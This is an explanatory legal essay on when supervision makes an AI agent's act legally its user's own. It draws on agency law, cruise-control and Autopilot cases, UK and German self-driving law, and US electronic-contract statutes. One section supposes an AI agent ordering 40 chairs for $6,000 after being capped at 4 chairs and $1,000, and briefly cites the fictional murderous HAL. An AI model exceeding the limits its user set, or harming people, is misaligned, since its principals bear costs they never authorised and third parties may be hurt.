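# When a human's supervision makes an AI agent's act legally their own

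## What it means in law for an act to be a person's own

Most legal consequences begin with an act, such as ordering goods, sending a notice or injuring a neighbour. Before a court can decide what anybody owes, it has to decide whose act it was, a step called attribution. The answer is usually obvious, but it is harder to determine when one person acts through another, a situation covered by the common law's long-standing rules of agency. People now also act through AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for a user, such as buying goods, sending messages or deleting files. How the user supervises the software can change whether the law treats its act as the user's own.

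In this example, a small firm's AI agent orders 40 office chairs from an online shop at $150 each. The firm's office manager supervises the agent, which means directing it, approving what it does, setting rules for it or watching it. The order looks the same to the shop in every version of the example, and only the manager's part in it changes.

In one version, she sits at the screen and chooses each step as it happens, from the shop and the model to the quantity of 40 and the placing of the order. This is live direction, in which the software carries out her choices. In another, she tells the AI agent that the office needs chairs and goes back to her work. The agent fills a basket but does not place the order until she presses "confirm". This is approval, in which the machine proposes an act and a person accepts it before it takes effect.

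Or the manager may have done all her supervising in March, by writing a standing instruction to buy one chair from this shop for every new employee, at no more than $200 a chair. In June the AI agent reads a staff list, counts 40 names and orders 40 chairs. Her instruction is a template, meaning a form, rule or standing instruction that a machine later applies to individual cases. The writer of a template may know nothing about a particular order. Under monitoring, the AI agent chooses and orders the chairs itself while the manager watches a log and can press a button to cancel any order within ten minutes.

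Real products mix these. A manager may well approve each basket under a price ceiling that she set months ago and has since forgotten.

### Three questions about one order

Asking whether the order was "really" the manager's, or the firm's, runs three questions together.

One question is whether the firm must take the chairs and pay the shop $6,000. A court first decides whether to attribute the order to the firm, and only then whether the firm is liable, meaning that it must pay, perform or face punishment.

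Another question arises only under certain rules. Suppose the firm is spending a public grant, and the terms allow equipment purchases only if a named employee personally decided on them. This is a human-act requirement, meaning that the act has legal effect, or escapes some restriction, only if a human really spoke, decided or signed. Whether the requirement was met matters to the grant officer but not to the shop.

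Some rules also require fault, meaning knowledge, intent or carelessness, before a person is liable. If the firm needs only four chairs and the manager confirmed an order for 40 without reading the basket, her employer has a complaint against her for carelessness, whatever the shop can claim.

The answers can differ for the same act. Suppose the firm needed 4 chairs and the order for 40 came from the template. The manager had written the rule carefully and tested it, but the staff list contained an error that nobody could have expected her to spot. The firm may well owe the price, since the order came from its system under its rule. But no person decided to buy 40 chairs, so the firm has probably broken the grant condition, and the manager was not careless. Suppose instead that she was directing the agent live and typed an extra zero. The firm still owes the price, she arguably did decide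 to buy 40 chairs, though badly, and she was at fault. Fault can also occur alone. A manager who leaves the purchasing account open on a library computer, where a stranger uses it to order chairs, has been careless even if a court refuses to treat the stranger's order as the firm's.

### Acting through another person

Most of the vocabulary for the first question comes from agency law. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a text for students, describes the field's central idea: the law sometimes treats one person's actions as though another had done them. The usual reference for American law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made rules that is not a statute but that courts often follow.

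Under § 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, "manifests assent" to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. A legal agent in this sense is always a person and has little in common with an AI agent beyond the name.

A legal agent with authority can bind the principal. Under § 2.01, actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wants, given what the principal has said or done, so it can extend beyond the literal instruction. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send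 it. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150 over UPS at $100 and the postal service at $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to do this, because the job was urgent and nobody had named a price. An explicit limit changes the result. In a similar example in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the principal caps the cost at $100, and a legal agent who spends $150 anyway may have to cover the other $50.

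Under § 2.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and can trace that belief to the principal's own words or conduct. If a human buyer has ordered the firm's furniture from the same shop for years, and the firm privately tells her in May to stop, the shop can probably still hold the firm to an order she places in June, because nobody told the shop. Desai and Riedl point out that if the law always favoured principals, they could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones, and nobody would dare to deal with an agent.

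Authority has a limit that matters for supervised machines. Under § 3.04(3), if a person cannot delegate an act, a legal agent's performance of it does not count as the principal's. So authority may settle who pays for the chairs, but if the grant requires the named employee to decide personally, a deputy's decision does not meet that condition.

A person can also make an act their own through ratification, which means later accepting an act that someone did in their name without authority. Ratification gives the act the effect it would have had if it had been authorized from the start, but the person ratifying must know the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a US federal appeals decision about an unlawful advertising text, illustrates this. A marketer called AC Referral had texted Flemming Kristensen a loan offer. Click Media had hired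 AC Referral, and above Click Media in the chain were a broker of customer leads and then three payday lenders. Kristensen argued that all five had ratified the texts by taking the customers that the texts brought in.

Kristensen lost against all of them. AC Referral had never acted or claimed to act for the lenders or the broker, and a person can ratify only the act of an agent or a purported agent. Click Media was a closer case, since AC Referral was its agent, but Kristensen had no evidence that Click Media knew the texts broke the law. A principal without full knowledge still bears the risk if it knows enough to make a reasonable person investigate and ratifies without doing so. The court repeated the Restatement's example of a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building, accepts the purchase without inspecting it, and so bears the risk of expensive rewiring. Click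 Media had no comparable warning, because it knew only that AC Referral might advertise by text, which is common.

A manager who reads "40 chairs, $6,000" in the log and lets the delivery come seems to ratify the purchase, but one who reads only "furniture order completed" probably does not, unless something else in the log should have made her check. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, is worded more strictly, requiring "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. It would be hard to say that a manager who merely let the ten minutes run out had made such a decision.

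Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone, that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It applies only if a person committed the wrong.

### Why software is not a legal agent

That last condition rules out vicarious liability for the AI agent itself, because the agent is not a person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, reached this conclusion in a legal statement on AI harms, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who negligently misuses AI.

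The same obstacle stops an AI agent from being the firm's legal agent under the Restatement. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) quotes the official comments, under which an "inanimate object or a nonhuman animal" cannot be a principal or an agent. Under these comments, a child who shops online with a parent's permission can bind the parent to a purchase, even though she could not bind herself, but the computer she uses is not an agent.

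Beyond the definition, Desai and Riedl argue that agency rests on consent, which software cannot give. The rules that keep legal agents in line also work largely by threat. An agent who oversteps may become liable for the deal or lose pay, and one who conceals the principal's existence becomes a party to the contract. These threats cannot deter a program, which has no money to lose and no fear of losing it. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, traces many of AI's legal problems partly to its lack of legal personality. It raises the option of granting AI some legal personality, but adds that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it.

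Scholars disagree about how much of agency law to apply to AI agents. An article in Communications of the ACM proposes giving sufficiently sophisticated programs the status of legal agents, while Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems such as unequal information and divided loyalty.

Seng and Tan defend a simpler alternative: treating the software as an instrument of the person who uses it. Citing the Restatement, they give the example of a dog whose owner has trained it to fetch beer from the neighbourhood store and pays the store afterwards. If the dog goes one day on its own initiative, the owner still owes for the beer. The dog needs no authority for this, because in law the owner bought the beer by means of the dog. In the same way, the firm buys chairs by means of software. US legislation on electronic commerce starts from much the same idea in its rules on "electronic agents",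 its term for programs that act without a person's review at the time.

Seng and Tan also argued that programs were only "Weak AI", unable to take on a wide range of novel tasks, and therefore never truly autonomous. That is a poor description of the AI agents of 2026. But the instrument view doesn't depend on this claim, since it also covers the dog, which was autonomous enough to go to the store unasked.

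### When the software does something nobody chose

Suppose the manager told the AI agent to buy 4 chairs for at most $1,000, and it ordered 40 for $6,000.

If a court treated the AI agent as a legal agent, this order would fall outside its actual authority. The firm would owe the price only if the shop could show ratification or apparent authority, perhaps from earlier orders through the same account. If the shop could show neither, a human buyer could be personally liable, like the assistant with the extra $50. Here there is no human buyer, so the shop bears the loss. *Machines Without Principals*, an article on liability for autonomous machines, gives HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as the extreme case, and says HAL has become the agent of no one at some point before it turns murderous. Applying agency law this way is awkward for a shop, because narrower private instructions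 let the firm disown more of the software's mistakes, and the shop never sees those instructions.

On the instrument view, the program has no authority that it could exceed. An order from the firm's tool is the firm's order, subject to the ordinary defences of contract law, so the user bears the risk. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who favour the legal-agent approach, object that this treats different errors alike. The user may have given the program a wrong rule (a specification error), the program may have entered a contract that the user never authorised (an induction error), or the program may have malfunctioned. Chopra and White would leave the first loss with the user. In the other two cases, the user or the seller would bear the loss initially and then recover it from the program's operator, who has the most control over the program. They say the instrument view makes the user primarily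 liable for all three.

Seng and Tan answer that this objection assumes a single program. In Chopra and White's own example, an eBay auction, the bidder, the seller and eBay each have a program, so a court can ask whose program failed. This answer works well for eBay but helps less when a firm rents its AI agent from a developer and that one program misreads "4" as "40". The firm would then owe the shop and have to seek compensation from the developer, whose terms of service, Desai and Riedl expect, will probably disclaim perfect operation.

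Ratification is also hard to reconcile with the instrument view. If only the act of an agent or purported agent can be ratified, as in *Kristensen*, then strictly the firm has nothing to ratify when its own tool placed the order. A firm that knowingly keeps 40 chairs will presumably still have to pay for them, either because the order was already its own or because keeping the goods amounts to accepting them. American practitioners do not seem troubled by the mismatch. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to use the familiar categories of authority and ratification, and to ask whether the person or company that deployed the AI agent authorised what it did.

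Fault still matters on either view. Seng and Tan say that a user whose program causes harm is liable in negligence for the user's own lack of care in selecting, testing, operating or monitoring it. A manager who set sensible limits and watched the log therefore has a decent defence to a negligence claim, but not to the shop's invoice. Nor does care help with certain duties that a person cannot pass on, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The UK taskforce thinks that whoever owes such a duty will probably be liable when an AI causes the harm in question, even if using the AI was not negligent.

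## Drivers who leave the controls to a machine, 1949 to 2026

Drivers also cannot pass on their duty to obey the traffic rules, and courts decided this long before drivers could blame software. An autopilot holds an aircraft's course and altitude, and cruise control holds a car's speed, while a person stays in the seat and can take over. A speed set in advance on a dial is a simple template, and watching the road and the speedometer afterwards is monitoring.

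### An aircraft under "robot control"

On 18 July 1947 a US Army "Black Widow" fighter flying on automatic pilot at 220 miles per hour collided with a small Aeronca Cub over Wauseon, Ohio. The crash killed the Cub's pilot, Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, 18. The claimants sued the United States under a statute that makes the federal government liable for its employees' negligence, and a federal judge decided both claims in *Brouse v. United States* (District Court, N.D. Ohio, 1949).

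The army pilot said that he had been careful; he did not argue that the machine, rather than he, had been flying. He said that he looked in every direction every 15 seconds, never saw the Cub, and learned only after returning to base that he had hit it. At 220 miles per hour, the fighter covered nearly a mile between looks. The judge found that he had failed to keep a proper lookout, called the duty to keep one under robot control "unavoidable", and awarded $19,882.50 in all.

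*Brouse* is therefore a case about fault. The government paid because its employee had failed to look, not because using the automatic pilot was careless in itself. The decision offers much less guidance on a pilot who keeps a perfect lookout while the device suddenly steers into another plane.

### "I was not driving"

Milton Packin argued, as the army pilot had not, that he was not "driving" a car that the cruise control was operating. Police radar in New Jersey had caught his car at 69 miles per hour in a 50 zone. Packin testified that he had had his cruise control repaired early that morning and had then set it to 50. He did not look at the speedometer again until the car "took off", and he was stopping, or had just stopped, when a trooper flagged him down. He also argued that, if he was driving, the setting of 50 proved that he had meant to obey the limit.

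In *State v. Packin* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 1969), the judges held that a motorist who entrusts the car to an automatic device is still driving it, and is "no less responsible for its operation" if the device fails to do something that the law requires of the motorist. For the sake of public safety, they reasoned, a driver cannot escape the traffic rules by delegating to a machine a task that the driver would normally perform. Packin's good intentions were no defence to speeding, because the offence required no intent. The judges added that he "had but to touch the brake" to switch the device off.

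Police in Kansas caught Keith Baker driving 77 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He offered evidence that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that he had hit the off button, hit the coast button and tapped the brakes without any immediate effect. The trial judge refused to hear this evidence, convicted him and fined him $10.

Baker's lawyer conceded that speeding was an absolute liability offence, so the state did not have to prove a guilty state of mind. But he argued that a crime still requires a voluntary act, and that Baker had not voluntarily driven at 77. He also argued that Baker was not legally the "driver" at that moment, because Kansas law defined a driver as someone in "actual physical control" of the vehicle.

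In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas accepted part of the first argument in principle. A driver would have a defence if the speeding resulted from an unforeseen event that the driver neither caused nor could prevent. But Baker had chosen to drive, switched on the cruise control himself, and managed to stop when the police told him to. The court held that he was "the agent in causing the act of speeding", using "agent" in its everyday sense of someone who brings something about. It dismissed the "actual physical control" argument in one sentence. The stuck device was not a defence, though it might have earned him some leniency.

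### Why failed brakes are different

Baker relied on cases in which other drivers had escaped conviction after a mechanical failure. The Minnesota Supreme Court had cleared a man who ran a flashing red light when his brakes failed without warning. A Connecticut court had cleared a speeding driver after a spring in the throttle broke, through no fault of his own.

The Court of Appeals of Kansas answered that brakes and a throttle are essential to operating a car, whereas cruise control is a device to which the driver "has voluntarily delegated partial control". Nobody can drive without brakes, so a driver whose brakes fail has not delegated anything, but one who switches on cruise control has delegated a task the driver could have kept, and remains answerable for how the device performs it.

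The New Jersey judges had distinguished the Minnesota case on a different ground, that the driver there had no chance to correct the failure, while Packin could have braked. The two explanations lead to the same result for Packin, but they may not for Baker, who said that he had tried the brakes. His evidence deserved a hearing if responsibility depends on the chance to intervene, but it was irrelevant if responsibility depends on the choice to delegate, as the Kansas court mostly held.

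The choice to delegate can also be an unstable test. Cruise control was an optional extra in 1977, but a device can become so ordinary that nobody regards using it as a choice. Not every court excused drivers whose brakes failed, either. The Ohio Supreme Court had reinstated the conviction of a city bus driver who failed to stop at a stop sign, although he had no warning of the defect and someone else maintained the bus.

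Packin and Baker faced small penalties for offences that needed no fault, so their cases settle little beyond attribution. Westbrook (2017), in *The Google Made Me Do It*, proposes that the law on self-driving cars treat such offences differently from crimes that require fault. The human operator would remain liable for minor infractions and strict-liability offences, but could seek reimbursement from the manufacturer for the strict-liability offences. Liability for crimes of intent would depend on what the operator actually intended, and a manufacturer might itself be liable for negligent homicide.

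### Prosecuting the person who was supposed to watch

Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise steer the car as well as accelerate and brake. Engineers class them as Level 2, or partial automation. The driver must still watch the road and take over whenever the system misses something.

The first homicide charge concerned a more automated car. In March 2018 an Uber test car, a Volvo SUV with experimental self-driving software, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police said that Rafaela Vasquez, the paid safety driver, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Arizona prosecutors declined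 to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She first pleaded not guilty, then in July 2023 pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Tesla's Autopilot, an ordinary consumer product, in December 2019 when his car left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. As Krisher and Dazio reported in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot* (2022), California prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and he at first pleaded not guilty. He later pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in June 2023.

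The charging documents against Riad did not mention Autopilot, apparently because prosecutors saw no need to explain who had been driving. When Krisher and Dazio asked about the case, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, said that no car on sale could drive itself and that every state held the human driver responsible for operating the vehicle. But because both defendants entered pleas, no jury had to decide how much a driver's reliance on the machine should count when the crime requires serious carelessness.

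A newer case may put that question to a jury, though its facts are unusual. In 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026), a July post on Marquette University Law School's faculty blog, gives the car's speed as 73 miles per hour and reports a manslaughter charge that was still pending. The post counts this as only the second prosecution of a driver for misusing an automated driving system, but it leaves out Vasquez.

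If investigators are right that the Katy driver pressed the accelerator, he or she was doing some of the driving. But the law professor who wrote the post warns against reading too much into the word "overridden", because pressing a Tesla's accelerator may leave some of its automatic functions running, as had already happened in Florida.

### One driver, one manufacturer and one crash

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton to Key Largo. He was on the phone to an airline. On Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road, he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

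The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court, Southern District of Florida, 2025), issued before trial, sets out undisputed facts that are very bad for McGee, the driver. Autopilot limited itself to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he had pressed the accelerator and was going 62. If he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. In the three months he had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he was ignoring its warnings to pay attention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On this trip he had already done enough to trigger one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

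McGee told the police "I was driving" and never claimed otherwise. He later testified that he had known it was his job, not the car's, to spot a stop sign. The New Jersey judges had taken the same view in 1969.

He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible alert about them and never applied its emergency brakes. Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software still let McGee activate it on Card Sound Road.

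Benavides' estate and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge left the jury two theories of defective design, that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not built to handle and that it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. On the second theory, an expert for the plaintiffs argued that a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

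In August 2025 the jury found that the defect and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

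Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. It argued that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom refused in February 2026, and Insurance Journal (2026) quotes her conclusion that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the appeal was pending in July 2026.

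Several outside groups filed briefs for Tesla that month. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial, or at least to cut the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to what it sees as a new duty on carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, challenged only the punitive damages, arguing among other things that a court should not impose them when someone else was mainly at fault. If the appeals court accepts only this last brief, Tesla will still owe its share of the compensation.

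### How the fault can be shared if the driver is still the driver

The jury divided responsibility for the injuries between McGee, who drove through a stop sign without looking, and Tesla, which had years earlier designed and sold a car that the jury thought defective. It did not find that McGee was two-thirds of the driver and Autopilot the rest, so the verdict is not a retreat from *Packin*.

The case went to the jury on strict product liability, which depends on the condition of the product and not on the maker's fault. To win compensation, the plaintiffs therefore did not need to show that Tesla had been careless, that Tesla was driving, or that Autopilot was Tesla's representative in the car. The punitive award did require serious misconduct, which is one reason it is the more vulnerable part of the judgment.

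Under product law, manufacturers should also plan for "foreseeable misuse", so the same 23 strikeouts could count against both McGee and Tesla. They showed that McGee habitually ignored the road and that Tesla's car had repeatedly recorded this and kept restoring his access to Autopilot. Tesla's strongest reply is that people dropped their phones and missed that junction long before Autopilot existed, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have crashed without it. The jury evidently still thought that the design made a difference.

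McGee kept all his duties as a driver, and nobody suggested that Tesla should pay a third of his $1,000 fine. Marquette University Law School reports that he paid the fine in addition to the civil settlement, and the author considers the fine little more than a slap on the wrist.

### Whether drivers can do the watching

All of this assumes that a person can sit in a car that steers itself and keep paying attention. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) examines two crashes in which the drivers did not. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a monitoring system checks that they are watching the road.

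In February 2024, one of the Fords hit a stationary Honda on a Texas interstate at about 75 miles per hour and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been busy with the navigation screen, and neither he nor the car braked. A week later in Philadelphia, the other Ford went through a 45-mile-per-hour work zone at 72 and hit a line of stopped cars, killing two people. Its driver had been drinking and had probably been using her phone.

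In both crashes, the vehicle just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle in time. The NTSB concluded that the Ford drivers had an adequate opportunity to do the same and named their failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. On that finding, the drivers could have done what the law required. But the agency attributed both failures partly to overreliance on the automation and faulted the system meant to keep the drivers attentive.

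Ford's system started a timer when the driver looked away from the road and reset it at any brief glance back. The Texas driver repeatedly looked away and kept resetting the timer with glances too short to see the Honda. The system also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it, so the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without setting off an alert. The army pilot of 1947 thought a look around every 15 seconds was a proper lookout, and a judge told him it was not. Ford in effect built a similar mistake into the car by counting any brief glance as attention to the road.

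These two crashes are good evidence that a car's attention check may be satisfied when the driver is not paying attention. They cannot show how often drivers stop watching, because there are only two and they are in the record because they went wrong. One of the drivers was also drunk and would have been dangerous in any car. A manufacturer that relies on an attention check to keep drivers in charge has a weak defence if a jury asks what it did about foreseeable misuse. The NTSB recommended that Ford make its system add up short distractions over time and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. The NTSB does not decide liability, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil damages trials.

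Some critics call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame when the machine fails. Legislators can instead stop requiring the person to watch and treating the driving as theirs.

### The British user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relieves drivers of criminal responsibility for how some cars drive themselves. Regulators may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 system fails this test, however well it steers, because it needs a person to watch it. A British driver using Autopilot or BlueCruise, as the American cases describe them, would therefore still be responsible for the driving, as Packin was.

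When an authorised feature is switched on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. The user-in-charge does not commit offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. Courts in New Jersey and Kansas had rejected this same argument, that the person behind the wheel has not sped when the car speeds. The user-in-charge must still be fit and licensed to drive, and is responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

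The car can end this arrangement by issuing a transition demand, a signal for the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. The immunity ends when that period does, even if the person is still watching a film. An authorised car must also be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. This requirement matters because the Ford drivers missed a stationary car even though they were supposed to be watching, and a user-in-charge may lawfully have been doing something else for an hour.

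A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes over responsibility for how the car drives. It answers to a regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation, rather than receiving speeding tickets. It can also commit a crime by withholding safety information. Under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims of a crash that the car causes while driving itself, so they do not have to find a careless human first. The insurer may then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

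Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but no one on the road has the immunity yet. The government has scheduled the full scheme for the second half of 2027.

### German drivers and technical supervisors

Germany reached a similar practical result while still treating the person as the driver. Since 2017 its Road Traffic Act has provided that a person who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the car is the driver, even while not steering by hand. This statutory rule is close to the one in *Packin*, but the Act changed the standard of care. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer handle the driving.

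Suppose a driver in Britain and a driver in Germany are each reading email, as the rules allow, when their cars run a red light without warning. The British user-in-charge has committed no driving offence because the law does not treat them as driving. German law does treat the driver as driving, but the driver was probably not at fault, and German law does not fine a driver who was neither deliberate nor careless. In a compensation claim, German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, is liable to the victims even if the keeper was not at fault.

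In 2021 Germany added rules allowing vehicles with no driver on board to operate in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who is usually in a control room and can switch it off but does not have to watch it continuously. When the vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as a lorry blocking its lane, it can propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor assesses and may approve. Approving a manoeuvre does not make the supervisor the driver. A supervisor who carelessly approves one that injures someone can be liable, but the injured person has to prove the carelessness, because the presumption of fault applies only to drivers.

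## Contracts made by machines without review, 1971 to 2026

A contract depends on agreement, so the owner of an unattended machine that deals with customers can argue that nobody on the owner's side agreed to anything. Around 1970, an English court and an American court each had to decide what a company owed after its machine had dealt with a customer.

### A ticket machine and an insurer's computer

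In 1964 Francis Thornton drove up to a new automatic car park in the City of London, which had no attendant. A light turned from red to green, and a machine pushed out a ticket. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which exempted the company from liability for injuries to customers. Three hours later, Thornton was severely injured in an accident there while putting his things in the boot of his car. The trial judge found the company half to blame and awarded him about £3,637.

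In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd*, which the England and Wales Court of Appeal decided in December 1970 and which was reported in 1971, the company relied on a ticket issued by its machine. Lord Denning held that the ticket came too late. He reasoned that the owner of a machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in the slot. Thornton had accepted by driving up to the light, so the contract existed before the ticket appeared. A customer could at least in theory hand a ticket back to a clerk, but Denning noted that Thornton could only "protest to the machine, even swear at it".

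On this view, the company gave its agreement in advance, when it installed the machine and put up a notice of its charges, and nobody there needed to know that Thornton existed. The other two judges agreed that the company should lose because it had not given Thornton fair notice of the condition. Both declined to say exactly when the contract was formed, so Denning's analysis did not decide the case. Denning added that the company would lose even if the machine were "a booking clerk in disguise". The company did not try to disown its machine, since its whole defence relied on the ticket the machine issued.

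State Farm, an American car insurer, tried to disown a policy reinstatement issued by its computer. Alfred Bockhorst of Kansas had let his policy lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and told him about the accident. Dame forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the money. He told a claims adjuster about the accident the following Monday, and the head of the division handling the cheque soon learned of it too. The computer still processed the cheque. It had no data about the accident and issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October and did not tell Bockhorst until 18 November that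 he had no cover for the accident.

Under Kansas law, State Farm had waived its right to refuse cover only if it had known the facts and given up the right intentionally. The company argued that it had intended nothing, because the reinstatement was the unavoidable result of a computer's processes. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected that argument in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer if Dame had reported the accident. Several employees knew the facts before the notice went out, and the judges attributed their knowledge to the whole company.

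The judges combined what some employees knew with what a computer printed, and found an intention that perhaps no individual at State Farm had. This was easier because the computer had worked exactly as the company set it up and people had made the mistakes. The case is a weaker guide when a program does something its owner neither arranged nor knew about.

### The American statutes

American legislators later removed the need to find an employee who knew about the deal. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for the states to adopt, issued the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999. Nearly every state has enacted it, some with small changes. Congress passed a federal counterpart, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), in 2000.

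Under UETA, an electronic agent is a program or other automated means that independently starts an action or responds to a record "without review or action by an individual". E-SIGN has almost the same definition but adds "at the time of the action or response". An agent that places the June order under the office manager's standing instruction from March fits both definitions, because nobody looks at the order before it goes to the shop. If she approves the basket instead, an individual has reviewed the order, and placing it is her own act. Monitoring is harder to classify because neither statute defines "review". A manager who is reading the log as the order goes out has arguably reviewed it, while one who is at lunch has not.

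The classification matters little because the firm can be bound either way under § 9. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Attribution of electronic signature; effect*, which follows the uniform text, attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it "was the act of the person". The shop may prove this in any manner, for instance by showing how effective its password system is. But a password is only evidence, so a stranger's order from the account that the manager left open in the library does not become the firm's act just because the password was right. Once a court attributes an order to the firm, the order's effect depends on the context, any agreement between the parties and other law.

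According to the drafters' official comment, which is not part of the statute but which courts often consult, an "act of the person" can include an order that no person placed. The drafters wrote that a person's acts include those of human agents and those of an electronic agent, which they called a tool. In their examples, a purchase order is attributable to a person if she types her own name on it, if an employee with authority types it for her, or if her computer issues the order because she programmed it to buy goods when it receives certain stock figures. The drafters admitted that the rule might look obvious, but they wanted to make sure that nobody attributed the order to the machine.

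Arizona's statute, *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature*, expressly attributes a record to a person if it was the act of the person "or the person's electronic agent". The reference to electronic agents probably changes few results, since a court elsewhere can reach the same conclusion through the official comment. But it makes it harder for a firm to argue that an order was not its act because no human there did anything. The statute doesn't settle whose electronic agent a program is, which may be unclear when a firm rents one from a developer.

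*Automated transaction*, the Maine Legislature's version of Section 14, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An individual can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that she knows will make the shop's software complete the sale. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms. In their comment on Section 14, the drafters rejected any claim that a contract fails because no human had an intention when it was formed. When machines are involved, they wrote, the necessary intention "flows from" the programming and use of the machine.

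That theory suits the standing instruction well. In March the manager intended the firm to buy one chair for every new employee, and the June order carries out her intention. The theory suits an AI agent less well. She did not program the underlying model, and its developer had probably never heard of her firm, so nearly all the intention has to come from her use of the agent.

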